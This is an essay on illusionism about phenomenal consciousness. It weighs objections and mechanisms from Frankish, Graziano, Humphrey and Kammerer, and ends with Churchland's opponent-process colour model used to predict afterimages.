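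Tartaglia accepts that phenomenal properties are illusory but objects to explaining the illusion as a mere judgement. If he closes his eyes and judges that there is a vivid red patch, and nothing like a red patch exists anywhere, then he has no evidence for his judgement. It is like a tic that his wiring produces. Frankish can reply that a judgement may be a good guide to something it misdescribes. The best way to pick out Gregory's objects is to check whether they look like Penrose triangles, although none of them is one. In the same way, the woman's judgement could be a reliable sign that her eyes have adapted, even if it is false that she has a felt yellowness. But she cannot tell from her own point of view what makes her judgement reliable.

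Illusionists also have evidence that people can be wrong about their experience. If an image flickers, with a brief blank between showings, its colours can change repeatedly without people noticing. Dennett asks realists whether their phenomenal properties change too. If the properties change unnoticed, people are not authorities on them. If they do not change until the person notices, they look like products of the person's judgement. If the realist does not know, it is unclear what could settle the question. *Not Disillusioned* endorses Dennett's conclusion that the whole notion of phenomenal properties is a mess. But a realist can accept that the properties change unnoticed. The realist must then give up the claim that we cannot be wrong about our experiences, which Searle's objection needs, but can still hold that experiences have felt qualities.

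### Why yellow and not green?

Even if illusionists can answer both objections, they must explain why the illusion is of yellow. Knowing only that felt qualities are an illusion does not help the woman predict what colour the wall will look, just as knowing only that a card trick is a trick does not help someone predict which card the conjuror will produce.

Levine makes a deeper version of this complaint in his 2001 book *Purple Haze*, which raises objections to several materialist accounts of experience, including those that deny felt qualities. He questions whether anyone can explain how rich and definite our ideas of these qualities are unless the qualities exist. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, he holds that our idea of a felt quality has a substantial content, present to us in a way that the content of our idea of water is not. When the woman thinks about the look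 of the wall, he suggests, the quality itself is part of her thought. She thinks of this particular yellow and could tell it from a slightly greener one. Illusionists have to explain how introspection represents so many felt qualities so precisely if none exist.

Balog argues that illusionists cannot explain the idea of a felt yellow in the way we explain the idea of a unicorn, which people put together from ideas of horses and horns, because the idea of a felt yellow is too simple to have parts. She thinks illusionists face a dilemma. If the idea picks out a definite quality that nothing has ever had, this is a miracle. If it picks out no quality at all, our introspective thoughts are meaningless, or "mental junk". The philosopher Jesse Prinz adds that beliefs alone cannot account for the illusion, because experience is more fine-grained than belief.

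Frankish first answers that the presence of a real quality would not explain how a thought can be about it. A thought that contains a felt yellow is not automatically about yellow, just as a thought that contained iron filings would not automatically be about iron. Some mechanism would have to detect the quality and pass information about it to the rest of the mind, and illusionists could appeal to the same kind of mechanism without the quality.

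He also suggests that our ideas of felt qualities combine a general notion of a simple, private, directly known quality with an ability to recognise particular states of our own senses when they occur. The woman recognises the state of her eyes and brain and thinks of it as "this kind of felt quality". Frankish compares her to a gullible guest at a séance who says "that kind of ectoplasm". The guest may be pointing at a definite kind of thing, such as cheesecloth, and could tell it from other kinds, even though there is no ectoplasm.

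If this is right, illusionists have an answer to Balog's dilemma, because the idea gets its definiteness from the sensory state. But then the illusion does not explain why the wall looks yellow rather than green. That depends on the woman's sensory state, and so on how her eyes have adapted, and a realist can give the same explanation. This leaves illusionism to explain why she takes the state to have a felt quality at all.

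J Thomas Moros, a reader of Carlsmith's essay, compared seeing a blue sky with remembering his mother's name. The name is simply there when he wants it, with no felt quality. He could imagine knowing in the same way that his eyes were receiving light from a blue sky, and he asked why seeing is not like that. A good illusionist theory should explain why introspection produces the illusion for colours and pains but not for remembered names. Such an explanation would make a real prediction, which researchers could test by looking for mental states that the theory classifies wrongly.

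How much illusionists have to explain also depends on the kind of illusion they propose. *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?* distinguishes a "rich" illusion, in which the mind uses an incorrect representation, from a "sparse" one, in which the representation is incomplete and leads people to false conclusions. If the illusion is sparse, there may be no detailed inner picture of felt yellow to explain, only a lack of information about what the sensory state is.

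### A research programme

*Not Disillusioned* is Frankish's reply to the philosopher Georges Rey, who also defends illusionism but admits that some aspects of experience, especially of colour, seem to resist illusionist explanation. Frankish concedes that illusionists do not claim to have explanations for specific features of experience, or even to see how such explanations will go. They claim only that theirs is the most promising research programme and that our present sense of what it can explain may be unreliable. He also says that illusionists can at best offer "vague sketches" of how the illusion arises.

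The charge is correct if illusionism is meant to explain why the wall looks yellow, because the woman who learns that phenomenal properties are illusory should still give each of her five outcomes a probability of 0.2. But Frankish was not trying to answer that question. A physicist who says that an alleged psychic is a conjuror has not explained how the spoon bent, but the claim is useful because investigators will now watch the conjuror's hands instead of looking for a new force. Illusionism guides research in the same way. It becomes a fake explanation when someone offers it in place of the results of that research.

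Some illusionists think their view already makes a general prediction. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, a published exchange about illusionism, a defender argues that the view predicts that people will find it natural to talk about the qualities of their experiences, and compares it with a psychological theory of why people believe in ghosts. But everyone knew that people talk about such qualities before anyone proposed illusionism, so the prediction is not new. A theory of ghost belief would be more impressive if it also predicted who will report seeing a ghost and what kind of ghost they will describe.

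So illusionists, like defenders of weak emergence, are promising an explanation. Their promise is easier to check because they have to explain only what the woman says and believes, and anyone can hear her say "yellow".

### What did she observe?

If a realist and an illusionist both know how the eye adapts to colour, and both give a probability of 0.9 that the woman will say the wall looks yellow, then her saying so favours neither view, because the likelihood ratio is 1. Testing more afterimages will not help distinguish the views, because both sides can use every improvement in the science of vision.

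Suppose instead that the observation is the felt yellowness, not her report of it. The realist still gives it a probability of 0.9, but the illusionist gives it 0, because illusionism holds that no experience has a felt quality. If the felt yellowness occurs even once, illusionism is false, whatever the arguments from physics. Tallis and Balog think we make observations like this all day long, while illusionists deny that anyone has ever made one. Illusionists accept that the woman is strongly disposed to believe she has, but this disposition counts as a report in the sense used here, so the ratio is 1 again.

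People who think that illusionism fits the data perfectly and people who think that it is plainly refuted can therefore agree about how every experiment turned out while disagreeing about what the experiments have found. It also follows that nobody else can check the realist's extra observation. A realist can wonder whether the friend who says "yellow" has the feel that the woman would call green. An illusionist who knows that the two people's sensory states and reactions are the same thinks that no question remains.

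Two philosophers tried to describe the observation in a way that both sides could accept. Eric Schwitzgebel proposed listing clear cases of conscious experience and clear cases of its absence, and defining consciousness as the most obvious feature that the first group has and the second lacks. Martine Nida-Rümelin also proposed pointing to examples, such as being in pain or feeling sad, and to what they have in common. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish accepts that both methods pick out something real. But the methods don't show what the common feature is, and he thinks it could be a set of introspective states that make us believe we are acquainted with felt qualities.

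A reader of Carlsmith's essay made a similar argument against illusionism. If we can say what a felt blue is only by pointing to something in our experience, there is no independent standard that the experience could fail to meet. Whatever the brain is doing when we point would then be the felt blue. This is a good defence of the claim that "felt blue" refers to something, but Frankish can accept that claim as long as nobody adds that the thing is a simple inner quality. The two sides may then differ only over whether to call something "felt blue" if it lacks the supposed features.

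### The debunking argument

If reports are the observation, illusionists can argue that they are poor evidence for felt qualities. Suppose investigators trace every report of a flying saucer in some town to a weather balloon. The reports then give us no reason to believe in the saucer, however sincere the witnesses were. Frankish applies the same reasoning to phenomenal properties, understood as non-physical. Even many opponents of physicalism accept that physical processes are enough to explain what people say about their experiences. A zombie would say the same things with the same conviction. Our reports would therefore be just as likely without phenomenal properties, so they are no evidence that such properties exist.

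This argument can show only that the reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the probability of phenomenal properties unchanged. Frankish gets from "no evidence" to "illusion" by adding that something is more likely to be an illusion than to be real if it resists physical explanation and we can detect it from only one perspective. He thinks even a remote possibility that we are mistaken about phenomenal properties makes it reasonable to conclude that we are.

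Even someone who is 99% sure that phenomenal properties exist could come to think that they are probably illusory. Suppose this person thinks the properties' odd features are 200 times as likely if the properties are illusory as they are if the properties are real. Taking those features into account lowers the odds that the properties are real from 99:1 to 99:200, a probability of about 0.33. Someone who began completely certain would remain certain, so it matters a great deal whether acquaintance can make us certain.

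The result also depends on setting the ratio at 200. That figure might be reasonable for a conservative realist, who should expect a physical property to show up from more than one perspective. But a dualist expects phenomenal properties to resist physical explanation, so for a dualist the ratio is close to 1. Against dualists, Frankish has to rely instead on the principle that scientists should not accept radical theories if modest ones will do.

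Chalmers thinks debunking arguments are the best arguments for illusionism, and says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. But these arguments need an actual explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that doesn't mention consciousness, and there is no agreed explanation of this kind. Chalmers also suggests that consciousness might play a part in the mechanisms that produce the reports, or that the mechanisms might be the basis of consciousness. In either case, the causes of the reports would be closely connected with what the reports are about, unlike the causes of the saucer sightings.

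Conservative realists have an even simpler reply. If the look of yellow is a brain state, and this state causes the woman to say "yellow", then any explanation that includes the state includes the look. A physicist could explain why someone believes there is water in a glass by mentioning only hydrogen and oxygen, and nobody would conclude there was no water. The debunking argument is therefore strong against people who think felt qualities have no physical effects, but weak against people who identify those qualities with physical causes. Frankish has to answer the second group by asking again what makes the brain state a felt quality.

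### Which view should be the default?

Dennett argues that scientists should treat illusionism as the default theory and explore it thoroughly before turning to more exotic theories, especially since those make few, if any, predictions. Frankish reports this argument in *Not Disillusioned* and agrees with it. He adds that the more magical something seems, the easier it usually is to create the illusion of it than the real thing, so the difficulty of the hard problem is a reason to think the illusion problem will be easier.

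His main example of an exotic theory is Russellian monism, which Goff defends. Physics describes what particles do but not what they are in themselves, and Russellian monists think phenomenal properties fill this gap. Because these properties add nothing to what particles do, the theory is consistent with all of physics. Frankish says that, for the same reason, it predicts nothing about how any physical system will behave, including what the woman will say.

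Balog thinks we should reverse the order of inquiry and consider illusionism only after exhausting every other option. She holds that we have stronger reasons to believe in felt qualities than to believe that everything is physical. So each side wants to put the burden of proof on the other, and asking which theory predicts more cannot settle the dispute if they disagree about what a theory should predict.

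Dennett's complaint partly applies to his own side. If exotic theories deserve little confidence because they predict few experiences, then illusionism deserves little more, since Frankish admits that it explains no specific feature of experience. The better argument for trying illusionism first is practical. Researchers can publicly test an explanation of people's reports, so even a failure would teach us something.

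### Realist explanations and experience as a primitive

Realists about experience can be physicalists, as Balog is. She argues that the hard problem grips us because of the way we think about our experiences. When the woman attends to the yellowness and thinks about it, her concept of it contains the experience itself. Her thought and her experience then share the same felt quality, so she feels that she has direct insight into its nature. But having an experience is very different from analysing it scientifically, so no amount of information about neurons gives her the same insight. We would therefore find consciousness puzzling even if it were entirely physical.

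Balog's theory also gives a quick answer to Levine's question: the woman's idea of the colour is so definite because the colour experience is part of it. Frankish objects that the theory explains at most why we think experience could be non-physical, not how it could be physical. The theory does not predict that she will experience yellow either. Balog accepts that physical knowledge cannot explain why a particular brain state feels giddy, for example, and her account of why we find this puzzling would be the same if the state felt calm. In *Knowing What It's Like*, Levine asks how neural firing, however complex, could amount to the reddish-orange experience of a sunset. Balog's theory can explain why he continues to find this puzzling, but it does not answer his question.

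Other realists treat experience as a primitive, a basic feature of the world, like mass or electric charge, that nothing more basic explains. They therefore do not have to say how experience arises from matter that has none. They can add that we do not know why matter exists either, and that every theory has to take something as given. Illusionists object that physicists have done very well with a short list of basic features, that adding experience to the list would need a strong reason, and that people's reports do not provide one if physical causes fully explain them. Realists who count the felt quality of experience as an observation think that it provides an excellent reason.

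But even if experience is basic, that alone predicts no particular experience, for the same reason that strong emergence alone does not. Without a law linking brain states to experiences, someone who knows only that experience is basic has no more reason to expect to see yellow than someone who knows only that experience is an illusion.

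## Mechanisms offered for the illusion

Several illusionists have proposed mechanisms to explain why experiences seem to have felt qualities. A mechanism that is compatible with anything people might say about their experiences explains no more than a label does, so a good one has to predict some reports and rule out others.

### What a mechanism has to produce

Chalmers asks for a physical or functional explanation of problem reports, such as the claim that consciousness poses a problem. He grants that saying consciousness does pose a problem and people have noticed it could count as an explanation in some contexts. Here, though, he wants the neural or computational steps that lead people to make such reports.

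Many people say that consciousness is hard to explain or can't be physical. Some say that having an experience teaches a person something nobody could learn from outside, or that they can imagine someone who sees green where everyone else sees red. A mechanism may account for one of these reports but not the others. Other people reject such claims, and Chalmers thinks a complete solution should also explain why. He adds that realists need one as much as illusionists do. In 1990 he proposed a "coherence test", which requires a theory's explanation of reports about consciousness to fit its explanation of consciousness itself.

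A stricter standard comes from the discussion under a LessWrong post, *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*. A commenter signing as Nate set out what he took Yudkowsky's view to be. He advised starting with what causes people to talk about consciousness, rather than what consciousness is, because the concept may turn out to be confused but the talk is a physical fact either way. An explanation would then be an algorithm that claims to have qualia, and speaks of the redness of red, "for the same cognitive reasons" as humans do. Nate also wanted the algorithm, given an extra module and suitable starting conditions, to come up with John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. It should come up with Mary's room under different starting conditions. In that thought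 experiment, a scientist confined to a black-and-white room learns what it is like to see red when she leaves.

The phrase about reasons is needed because a tape recorder can also talk about the redness of red. Nate makes a comparison with a watch. Someone who opens the back and sees gears arranged in a way that would move the hands just as they do move can be confident that they understand the watch, even without taking it fully apart.

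One reader thought the standard too high, because many animals seem to have experiences and none of them invents thought experiments. Nate replied that the standard tests the theorist's understanding, not which creatures are conscious. The reply seems right, but the standard is easier to state than to meet. Yudkowsky, as Nate portrays him, claims to know many components of such an algorithm but does not list them. The post's author complained that Yudkowsky's public remarks single out the brain's modelling of itself without showing why it matters more than the many other odd things brains do, and gave the view a probability of about 15%. Yudkowsky's objection to "consciousness is emergent" can also be raised against "consciousness is self-modelling" when no algorithm is attached.

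People who aren't illusionists can accept either standard. In Nate's account, Yudkowsky expects to rescue the notion of qualia in a changed form, as physicists kept the word "heat" but changed what they meant by it.

### Frankish: reactions in outline

In his 2025 chapter, Frankish proposes that when light from a yellow surface reaches the eye and attention selects the signal, the signal sets off reactions across the brain. The person forms a belief about the surface, memories and associations become active, the body may respond, and the person becomes ready to say "that's yellow". Frankish follows Dennett in calling this "fame in the brain". For Frankish, the experience of yellow is this whole set of reactions, not something further that they produce.

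The brain also monitors these reactions, which is useful to a social animal. One person can try a new fruit and tell the others that it is bitter, but only if she can recognise her reaction to it. Her brain needs only a rough outline of each pattern of reactions to do this, so Frankish expects the monitoring system to leave out the detail. When she attends to her experience, she will then find something immediate and powerful that she can't describe or break into parts, and she will take it for a simple quality inside her.

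This predicts that experiences will seem simple and hard to put into words. It also allows judgements of similarity, because a system that compares patterns can class the yellow one as closer to the orange one than to the blue one. To explain certainty, Frankish imagines a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting that the alarm is going off. The recording can't be wrong, because playing it is how the alarm goes off. Similarly, a readiness to say "it seems yellow" is part of the yellow pattern, so anyone who says it sincerely is showing the pattern as well as reporting it.

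But people also feel certain that they have encountered a felt quality. Frankish has to explain that belief by the roughness of the monitoring, which doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Most of us can recognise a friend's walk from a distance without being able to say how, and we don't conclude that the walk has a simple, non-physical quality. The sketch explains why people struggle to describe yellow much better than why they think yellow could not be physical.

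It also gives no reason why the yellow pattern should be closer to the orange one. To derive that, someone would have to list the reactions to each colour and measure their overlap. Frankish does suggest that a person whom bananas make violently ill may react a little differently to yellow things in general. A realist can accept this effect and say that yellow looks the same to this person, who just likes it less. Frankish can't say this, because he identifies the experience with the reactions. Both views are compatible with the effect, so testing for it would not settle which is right.

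### Graziano: attention described as awareness

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2024) traces two statements by a man called Bob back to their causes. Bob says that there is a red apple in front of him. His speech areas produced the words by drawing on a network that handles concepts. This network drew on a model of the apple in his visual system, which depends on light from the apple. Bob also says that he has a subjective experience of the apple. Graziano argues that this statement must have the same kind of history. Bob's brain must contain information that describes him as having an experience, or he could not think or say that he has one.

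Having an experience would not by itself explain why Bob says he has one. His brain also has an intricate pattern of blood flow, but he can't introspect or describe it because, as far as anyone knows, his brain does not turn the pattern into information that reaches thought and speech. Whatever Bob is describing must be something his brain can detect and represent.

Graziano looks for something that can affect neurons, that roughly resembles consciousness as Bob describes it, and that changes when his reports change. His candidate is attention, the process by which some of the brain's representations win a competition for signal strength and so affect everything else more. Graziano thinks that because the brain has to control its attention, it keeps a simplified model of that attention, the attention schema, just as it keeps a model of the arm to control the arm. The model leaves out neurons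 and synapses because the brain doesn't need those details. It describes "a mind vividly possessing something in the moment", which Bob reports as awareness.

With his eyes shut, Bob can tell that his arm has a joint in the middle and is raised, but he can't sense its blood vessels. If he loses the arm, his brain's model of it may persist as a phantom limb. Nobody concludes that he has a second, ghostly arm, but Graziano thinks philosophers who look for a non-physical awareness make the equivalent mistake about attention. He prefers to call consciousness a caricature rather than an illusion, because a caricature is a distorted picture of something real.

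Graziano's main evidence is that attention and reported awareness nearly always go together. A driver who says she was not conscious of a road sign was almost certainly not attending to it. This is weak support for his particular theory, because rival theories also predict that the two go together. Cases in which one occurs without the other would tell us more. Researchers, including members of his own laboratory, have with some difficulty created conditions in which people attend to a thing without reporting awareness of it. On his theory, the brain's model has then missed something that attention is doing. If the model exists to help control attention, people should control their attention less well without awareness than with it. The view that awareness simply is attention gives no reason to expect this. The analogy with the arm also suggests an opposite case, like the phantom limb, in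 which people claim to be aware of something they are not attending to.

Graziano's work on the brain led him to place the model around the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. He weakens this claim by allowing that the model could be elsewhere or spread over many areas.

Attention schema theory predicts that awareness will seem to have no parts and no physical nature, and that people will be unable to stop believing in it, because the schema runs automatically. It predicts little about similarity judgements, and it doesn't predict any particular quality. The red in Bob's report comes from the visual model, which compresses the apple's complicated spectrum of reflected light into a colour. The attention schema adds "and I am aware of it", and would add the same words to a report of a green apple or a low hum.

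Two other weaknesses are more serious. First, Graziano specifies what the model depicts but does not derive it. A simplified model of attention might have led people to talk of a moving beam of light or a grasping hand, and it is not obvious why it should lead them to say that their experiences have an intangible feel. Second, he thinks that attention, the global workspace and integrated information may all describe one underlying process, the "deep, selective processing of information", so that a model of any of them would do. He welcomes this as convergence, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because evidence that awareness tracks the global workspace better than attention would no longer count against it.

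### Is it more than a law?

Aaron Schurger and Graziano claimed in *Consciousness Explained or Described?* (2022) that most current theories of consciousness are laws that describe when consciousness occurs without explaining it, but that attention schema theory does explain it.

The first half of the claim fits global workspace theory quite well. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. This regularity lets researchers predict which stimuli people will report, and it also explains how Bob can say that there is an apple. But all the information in the workspace is about the apple, and Graziano points out that none of it would lead Bob to add that he has an experience.

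Attention schema theory supplies the missing step. The mechanism it proposes has parts that one could alter, and damaging the brain's model of attention while leaving attention itself intact should change what Bob says about awareness but not what he says about apples. The theory therefore explains why Bob claims to be aware. A realist who wants to know why attending to an apple feels like anything will say that Schurger and Graziano have explained something else, the same objection Chalmers made to the theory that neural oscillations cause consciousness.

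Theories other than attention schema theory can offer the same kind of explanation. Graziano shows that adding a model of the workspace to global workspace theory gives it this form, and he does the same for integrated information theory. In each case the self-model explains the illusion, and attention is one guess about what it is a model of. Frankish's sketch, which has a model of reactions, explains the illusion in the same way, though with fewer details to test. The step from "simplified model of attention" to "intangible feeling" is more like a law than an explanation, at least until someone shows why that model should produce that description.

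### Humphrey: responses that turned inward

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who compared experience with Gregory's impossible-looking object, proposes an evolutionary history for the mechanism. Marcinčinová (2024) describes his account in *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention*. In this account, early animals responded to stimuli at the surface of the body in ways that expressed whether the stimulus was good or bad for them. Over time these responses stopped being outward movements and became private events in the brain, where they formed feedback loops between sensory and motor regions. The loops prolonged the activity into a "thick moment", and it could settle into a stable repeating pattern. An animal that monitors this pattern gets the impression that its sensations have a further, non-physical dimension.

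Humphrey separates perception, which tells an animal about the world, from sensation, which represents what is happening at its sense organs and how it feels about that. His best-known evidence comes from H.D., a woman who was blind from childhood until surgery in her twenties partly restored her sight, although her visual cortex no longer worked. She could recognise objects and began to find her way about by eye, but she insisted that she was still blind, and she became depressed. Humphrey thinks she had regained perception without sensation, and so lacked what makes seeing worth having.

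Humphrey thinks the illusion serves to make people enjoy existing, and so want to go on living, rather than to give them a new mental skill. He has therefore moved away from the word "illusion" and calls his position "phenomenal surrealism". He thinks a sensation that represents more than the physical facts need not be a mistake.

The account predicts that sensations will seem private, because the responses have moved inside, and that they will matter to us, which the other mechanisms mostly don't address. It also predicts that people can lose sensation and keep perception. The case of H.D. supports this, but it is only one case. She might have been depressed because the operation gave her much less useful sight than she had hoped for, an explanation that requires no theory of sensation.

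In *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, the philosopher François Kammerer objects that natural selection could have given our ancestors a strong desire to survive without making them think their inner lives were magical. Humphrey can reply that evolution often takes roundabout routes, but if so, the benefit is weak evidence for the mechanism.

On particular qualities, Humphrey writes that sensations depict our relation to a stimulus with "a paintbox of phenomenal concepts". The theory does not explain where these concepts came from, or why a given response uses one and not another. It does imply that a sting should feel bad. But yellow and green light are about equally useful to an observer, and the history of turned-in responses does not determine which of the two should look yellow.

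### Kammerer: an illusion that nobody can picture

Most people who learn about the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, soon accept that the lines are equal, even though they still look unequal. Hardly anyone accepts illusionism so readily. Philosophers have called it crazy, absurd and incoherent. Kammerer calls the task of explaining this resistance the *illusion meta-problem*, and Chalmers calls it the resistance problem.

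Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, argues that strong belief does not fully explain the resistance. He is very sure that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he lacks them and is hallucinating. He cannot, however, form a clear idea of seeming to have an experience of red while having none. Ordinary mistakes about experience are easier to imagine. A blindfolded student at an initiation, told that a razor is about to cut his throat, may judge that he is in pain when someone touches him with an icicle, and then realise that he only felt cold. But nobody can picture a case in which everything seemed to the student exactly as if he were in pain and he was not.

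Kammerer proposes that people introspect using an innate theory of mind, the same one they use to understand others. It works automatically and unconsciously, and does not change when they learn that it is wrong. According to this naive theory, things appear to a person because she is in some inner state, and what appears to her is whatever that state resembles most. An experience of a red rose would then be the inner state that most resembles a red rose being there.

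Suppose Julie seems to see a red rose. The naive theory says that she is in the state that most resembles the presence of a rose. She could be in that state when there is no rose, so we can easily imagine that she is hallucinating. Now suppose she seems to *have an experience* of a red rose. By the same rule, she must be in the state that most resembles having that experience. Nothing resembles the experience as closely as the experience itself, so anyone who seems to have it does have it. The rule also works in the other direction. If Julie has the experience, she is in the state that most resembles it, so it appears to her that she has it.

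Kammerer concludes that people will find it contradictory to say that an experience appears without existing, and will also think that nobody can have an experience that doesn't appear to them. They will think this even if, as Kammerer believes, they have no experiences of the kind the naive theory describes. He avoids the contradiction by using a different notion of appearance, in which something appears to a person if she is involuntarily disposed to believe in it and remains so despite what she knows. In that sense experiences can appear without existing, though saying so will still sound wrong.

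Kammerer's derivation is the most impressive of the four because it shows step by step how certainty follows from a few principles. Frankish and Graziano describe a rough model and then say that people will take it for something simple or intangible. An earlier version of Kammerer's theory predicted only that people cannot imagine a false appearance of experience. He derived the other prediction by replacing an arbitrary-looking assumption with the more general rule about resemblance. The theory also predicts that people who try to attend to how an experience appears, apart from the experience itself, will find nothing extra, as many philosophers have reported.

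Philosophers have believed since at least Descartes that we cannot be wrong about our experiences, and Kammerer built his theory to explain this belief. He offers it as a "how possibly" explanation and gives no independent evidence that our theory of mind contains the rule about resemblance. He argues that the rule is plausible because versions of it appear throughout the history of philosophy, from Aristotle's and Epicurus's theories of perception onwards. Psychologists might look for better evidence. If people use the same theory to understand others and to introspect, those who think unusually about other minds should perhaps also find illusionism less absurd, or absurd in a different way.

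Kammerer's theory explains our certainty about experience but not the particular qualities of experiences. He thinks the concept of an experience of red has two parts, a general notion of experience and the ordinary ability to recognise red things. His explanation relies on the general notion, which is the same for every colour, sound and smell. He takes the ability to recognise red for granted, so his theory gives the woman at the wall no reason to expect yellow. It can explain why, once she sees yellow, she will not accept that she was mistaken.

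### Rich or sparse?

Kammerer also uses people's resistance as evidence about whether the illusion is sparse, meaning it comes from missing information, or rich, meaning it comes from false information. A sparse illusion resembles a stage trick in which a black cloth against a dark background hides a woman's head. The spectators do not see a head, and some of them think they see that she has none. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a rich one. Kammerer compares sparse illusions to lies of omission and rich ones to lies of commission. He counts the illusion in Graziano's theory as sparse and the one in Humphrey's as probably rich.

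Sparse illusions are easier to explain, because a brain that saves effort will naturally keep simplified models. It is harder to see why a brain would evolve a model of something that doesn't exist. Graziano makes much the same point against the idea that the model of consciousness represents nothing, since the brain's other models represent real things it needs to track.

Kammerer nevertheless argues that the illusion must be rich. People readily accept that white light is a mixture of colours, or that the icons on a computer screen stand for something much more complicated. If introspection merely left things out, they should accept just as readily that their experiences are physical, but they don't. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 27% of respondents accepted or leaned towards a non-physical view of the mind, and only 16% thought zombies inconceivable. Kammerer thinks this is because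 the truth about experience contradicts how it appears in introspection, whereas the truth about white light only adds to what people see.

The argument is good but not decisive. Graziano notes that most people at first rejected Newton's account of white light. Newton could use a prism to show doubters the colours, but there is no comparable demonstration for experience. People may resist an account longer when they cannot check it, even if their original representation is only incomplete. Kammerer would answer that lack of proof explains why people do not believe illusionism, but not why they can hardly conceive of it. That reply helps against the sparse account only if conceiving of experience as physical is as hard as conceiving that one has no experience, and many physicalists seem to find the first easy.

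### What is left when the talk is explained

Even if one of these mechanisms, or some combination, were right in every detail, many people would say that it explained what we say about the feeling but not the feeling. Chalmers holds that no account of our judgements about consciousness could solve or dissolve the problem by itself.

Graziano thinks that asking where in the mechanism consciousness resides is like asking which part of a car contains its "drive-around essence". He and Frankish also ask how people could ever come to talk about a feeling over and above the brain's activity. Neurons would need some way of detecting it, and nobody has found one. This is a form of the debunking argument, which a realist can answer by identifying the feeling with physical activity.

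Steven Byrnes gives a different explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes him as a physicist, AI researcher and amateur neuroscientist, and discusses his 2024 series of essays on how people model their own minds. In a discussion of the series, he pointed out that people associate a concept such as "carrot" with a certain shape, colour, taste and origin. If an object has only some of these, people feel that there is a further question whether it is *really* a carrot, even after they know all its properties. He thinks that no such question exists, and that "but is it really consciousness?" seems compelling for the same reason.

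One reader answered Byrnes with an analogy about a plastic carrot, perfect in shape, colour and even taste. A chemist who has seen no other plants insists that it has every property that matters, and a botanist replies that it will not grow. The botanist is pointing to an ordinary property that the chemist left off the list. The reader thought Byrnes's list was also too short, particularly about vision, because people who see something describe a detailed image with depth and position, quite unlike a hunch that something is there. Byrnes attributed the difference to different areas of the cortex, which hold different kinds of information and use it differently. In blindsight, for instance, a patient might say that he sees nothing but somehow feels that something is moving on the left, because visual information has reached one area and not another. The reader agreed that this could be the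 right kind of explanation, but said someone would still have to work through the properties of such reports one by one.

Byrnes is less confident about the hard problem itself. He cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's question of what "breathes fire into the equations" of a complete physics, so that a universe exists at all. No experiment could answer it, because any experiment would only confirm the laws. Byrnes suspects that, similarly, an illusionist theory of consciousness might account for every experiment, introspective report and book of philosophy and still leave a question of this kind, which he would call "the impossible problem" instead of the hard one. He adds that the idea might be stupid.

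If he is right, critics cannot fairly blame illusionism for leaving the question open. Every observation, including his writing the comment, would be equally probable on every answer, so the likelihood ratio would always be 1 and any answer would be empty in the sense the critics complain of.

The same reader doubted that the question is out of reach. Suppose a drug makes people see ghosts, and there is a dispute about whether the ghosts belong to fundamental physics or the brain makes them up. If thousands of descriptions showed that a ghost's brightness was always exactly proportional to its height, it would become harder to believe that the brain was making them up. The reader argued that an elegant mathematical structure in experience would likewise favour the view that experience is fundamental. But the brain also codes information in orderly ways, so an illusionist might expect a good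 deal of structure too. Finding out how much would require a theory of the structure of experience.

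## Accounts that do predict particular experiences

Researchers understand the structure of colour experience better than that of any other part of experience. They know which colours look alike and which never mix, and their models of the eye and brain reproduce much of this. With one of these models, someone can work out, before the woman turns round, what colour the white wall will look to her.

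### Three channels

The German physiologist Ewald Hering suggested in 1872 that red and green oppose each other in vision, as do yellow and blue. Scientific American's *"Impossible" Colors* compares each pair to the muscles that bend and straighten an arm, since nobody can do both at once. This would explain why people see greenish blues and reddish yellows but normally no reddish greens. It also suggests why orange always looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while one particular red has no trace of any other colour. Nothing in the light corresponds to this difference, as *Philosophy and Color* points out, so the explanation has to come from the perceiver.

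The psychologists Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson later built a quantitative model on Hering's idea. It starts with three kinds of cone cell in the retina, which respond most strongly to long, medium and short wavelengths (L, M and S cones). Three channels then compare their signals. Churchland (2007), in *Chimerical Colors*, a chapter of his book *Neurophilosophy at Work* that first appeared as an article in 2005, gives a simplified version in which every activity level runs from 0 to 100 and B is the brightness of the surroundings:

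Green–red = 50 + (L − M)/2

Blue–yellow = 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2

Black–white = 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

Each channel rests at 50. The first signals red above 50 and green below it, the second signals yellow or blue, and the third white or black. Middle grey is 50 in all three.

These equations reproduce the arrangement that Albert Munsell had worked out much earlier by putting similar colours next to each other. Munsell's colours form a solid shaped like two cones joined at the base, with white at the top, black at the bottom and the strongest hues around a tilted equator. In the model, the equator tilts because the strongest hues require different amounts of activity in the eye's three kinds of cone cells. A strong yellow requires full activity in two kinds and none in the third, which places it two-thirds of the way up from black to white. A strong blue requires full activity in only one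 kind, so it is darker.

Churchland explains afterimages by adding that opponent cells cannot stay far from 50 for long. Cells above that level fatigue and slide back towards it, while cells held below it build up reserves and creep upwards. When the stimulus changes, the accumulated shift lasts for a few seconds and adds to the new signal.

Suppose the purple-blue patch produces activity of 30 in the woman's L cones, 10 in her M cones and 90 in her S cones. This puts her green–red channel at 60 and her blue–yellow channel at 15. After a minute of staring, the channels drift to, say, 52 and 40, shifts of −8 and +25. An unadapted eye facing a white wall would have both channels at 50. The shifts put hers at 42 and 75, and because the wall is bright, she should see a pale yellow with a hint of green.

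The same procedure works for any pair of colours, even when few people would guess the result. Someone who stares at a pink circle on a grey background and then looks at a large area of the same pink should see a grey circle on it, because their response to pink has faded without their noticing. With a coarse list of 53 colours, Churchland counts 2,809 combinations of colour and background. He tried 280 of them on himself and found the predictions strikingly accurate.

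### Colours that no surface has

The equations allow only certain combinations of channel activity, roughly those in Munsell's solid. But each channel could take any value from 0 to 100, so the model implies that the visual system can be in states that no ordinary surface can produce. Churchland proposed that staring could push the channels into these states, and that the model would predict what people would then see.

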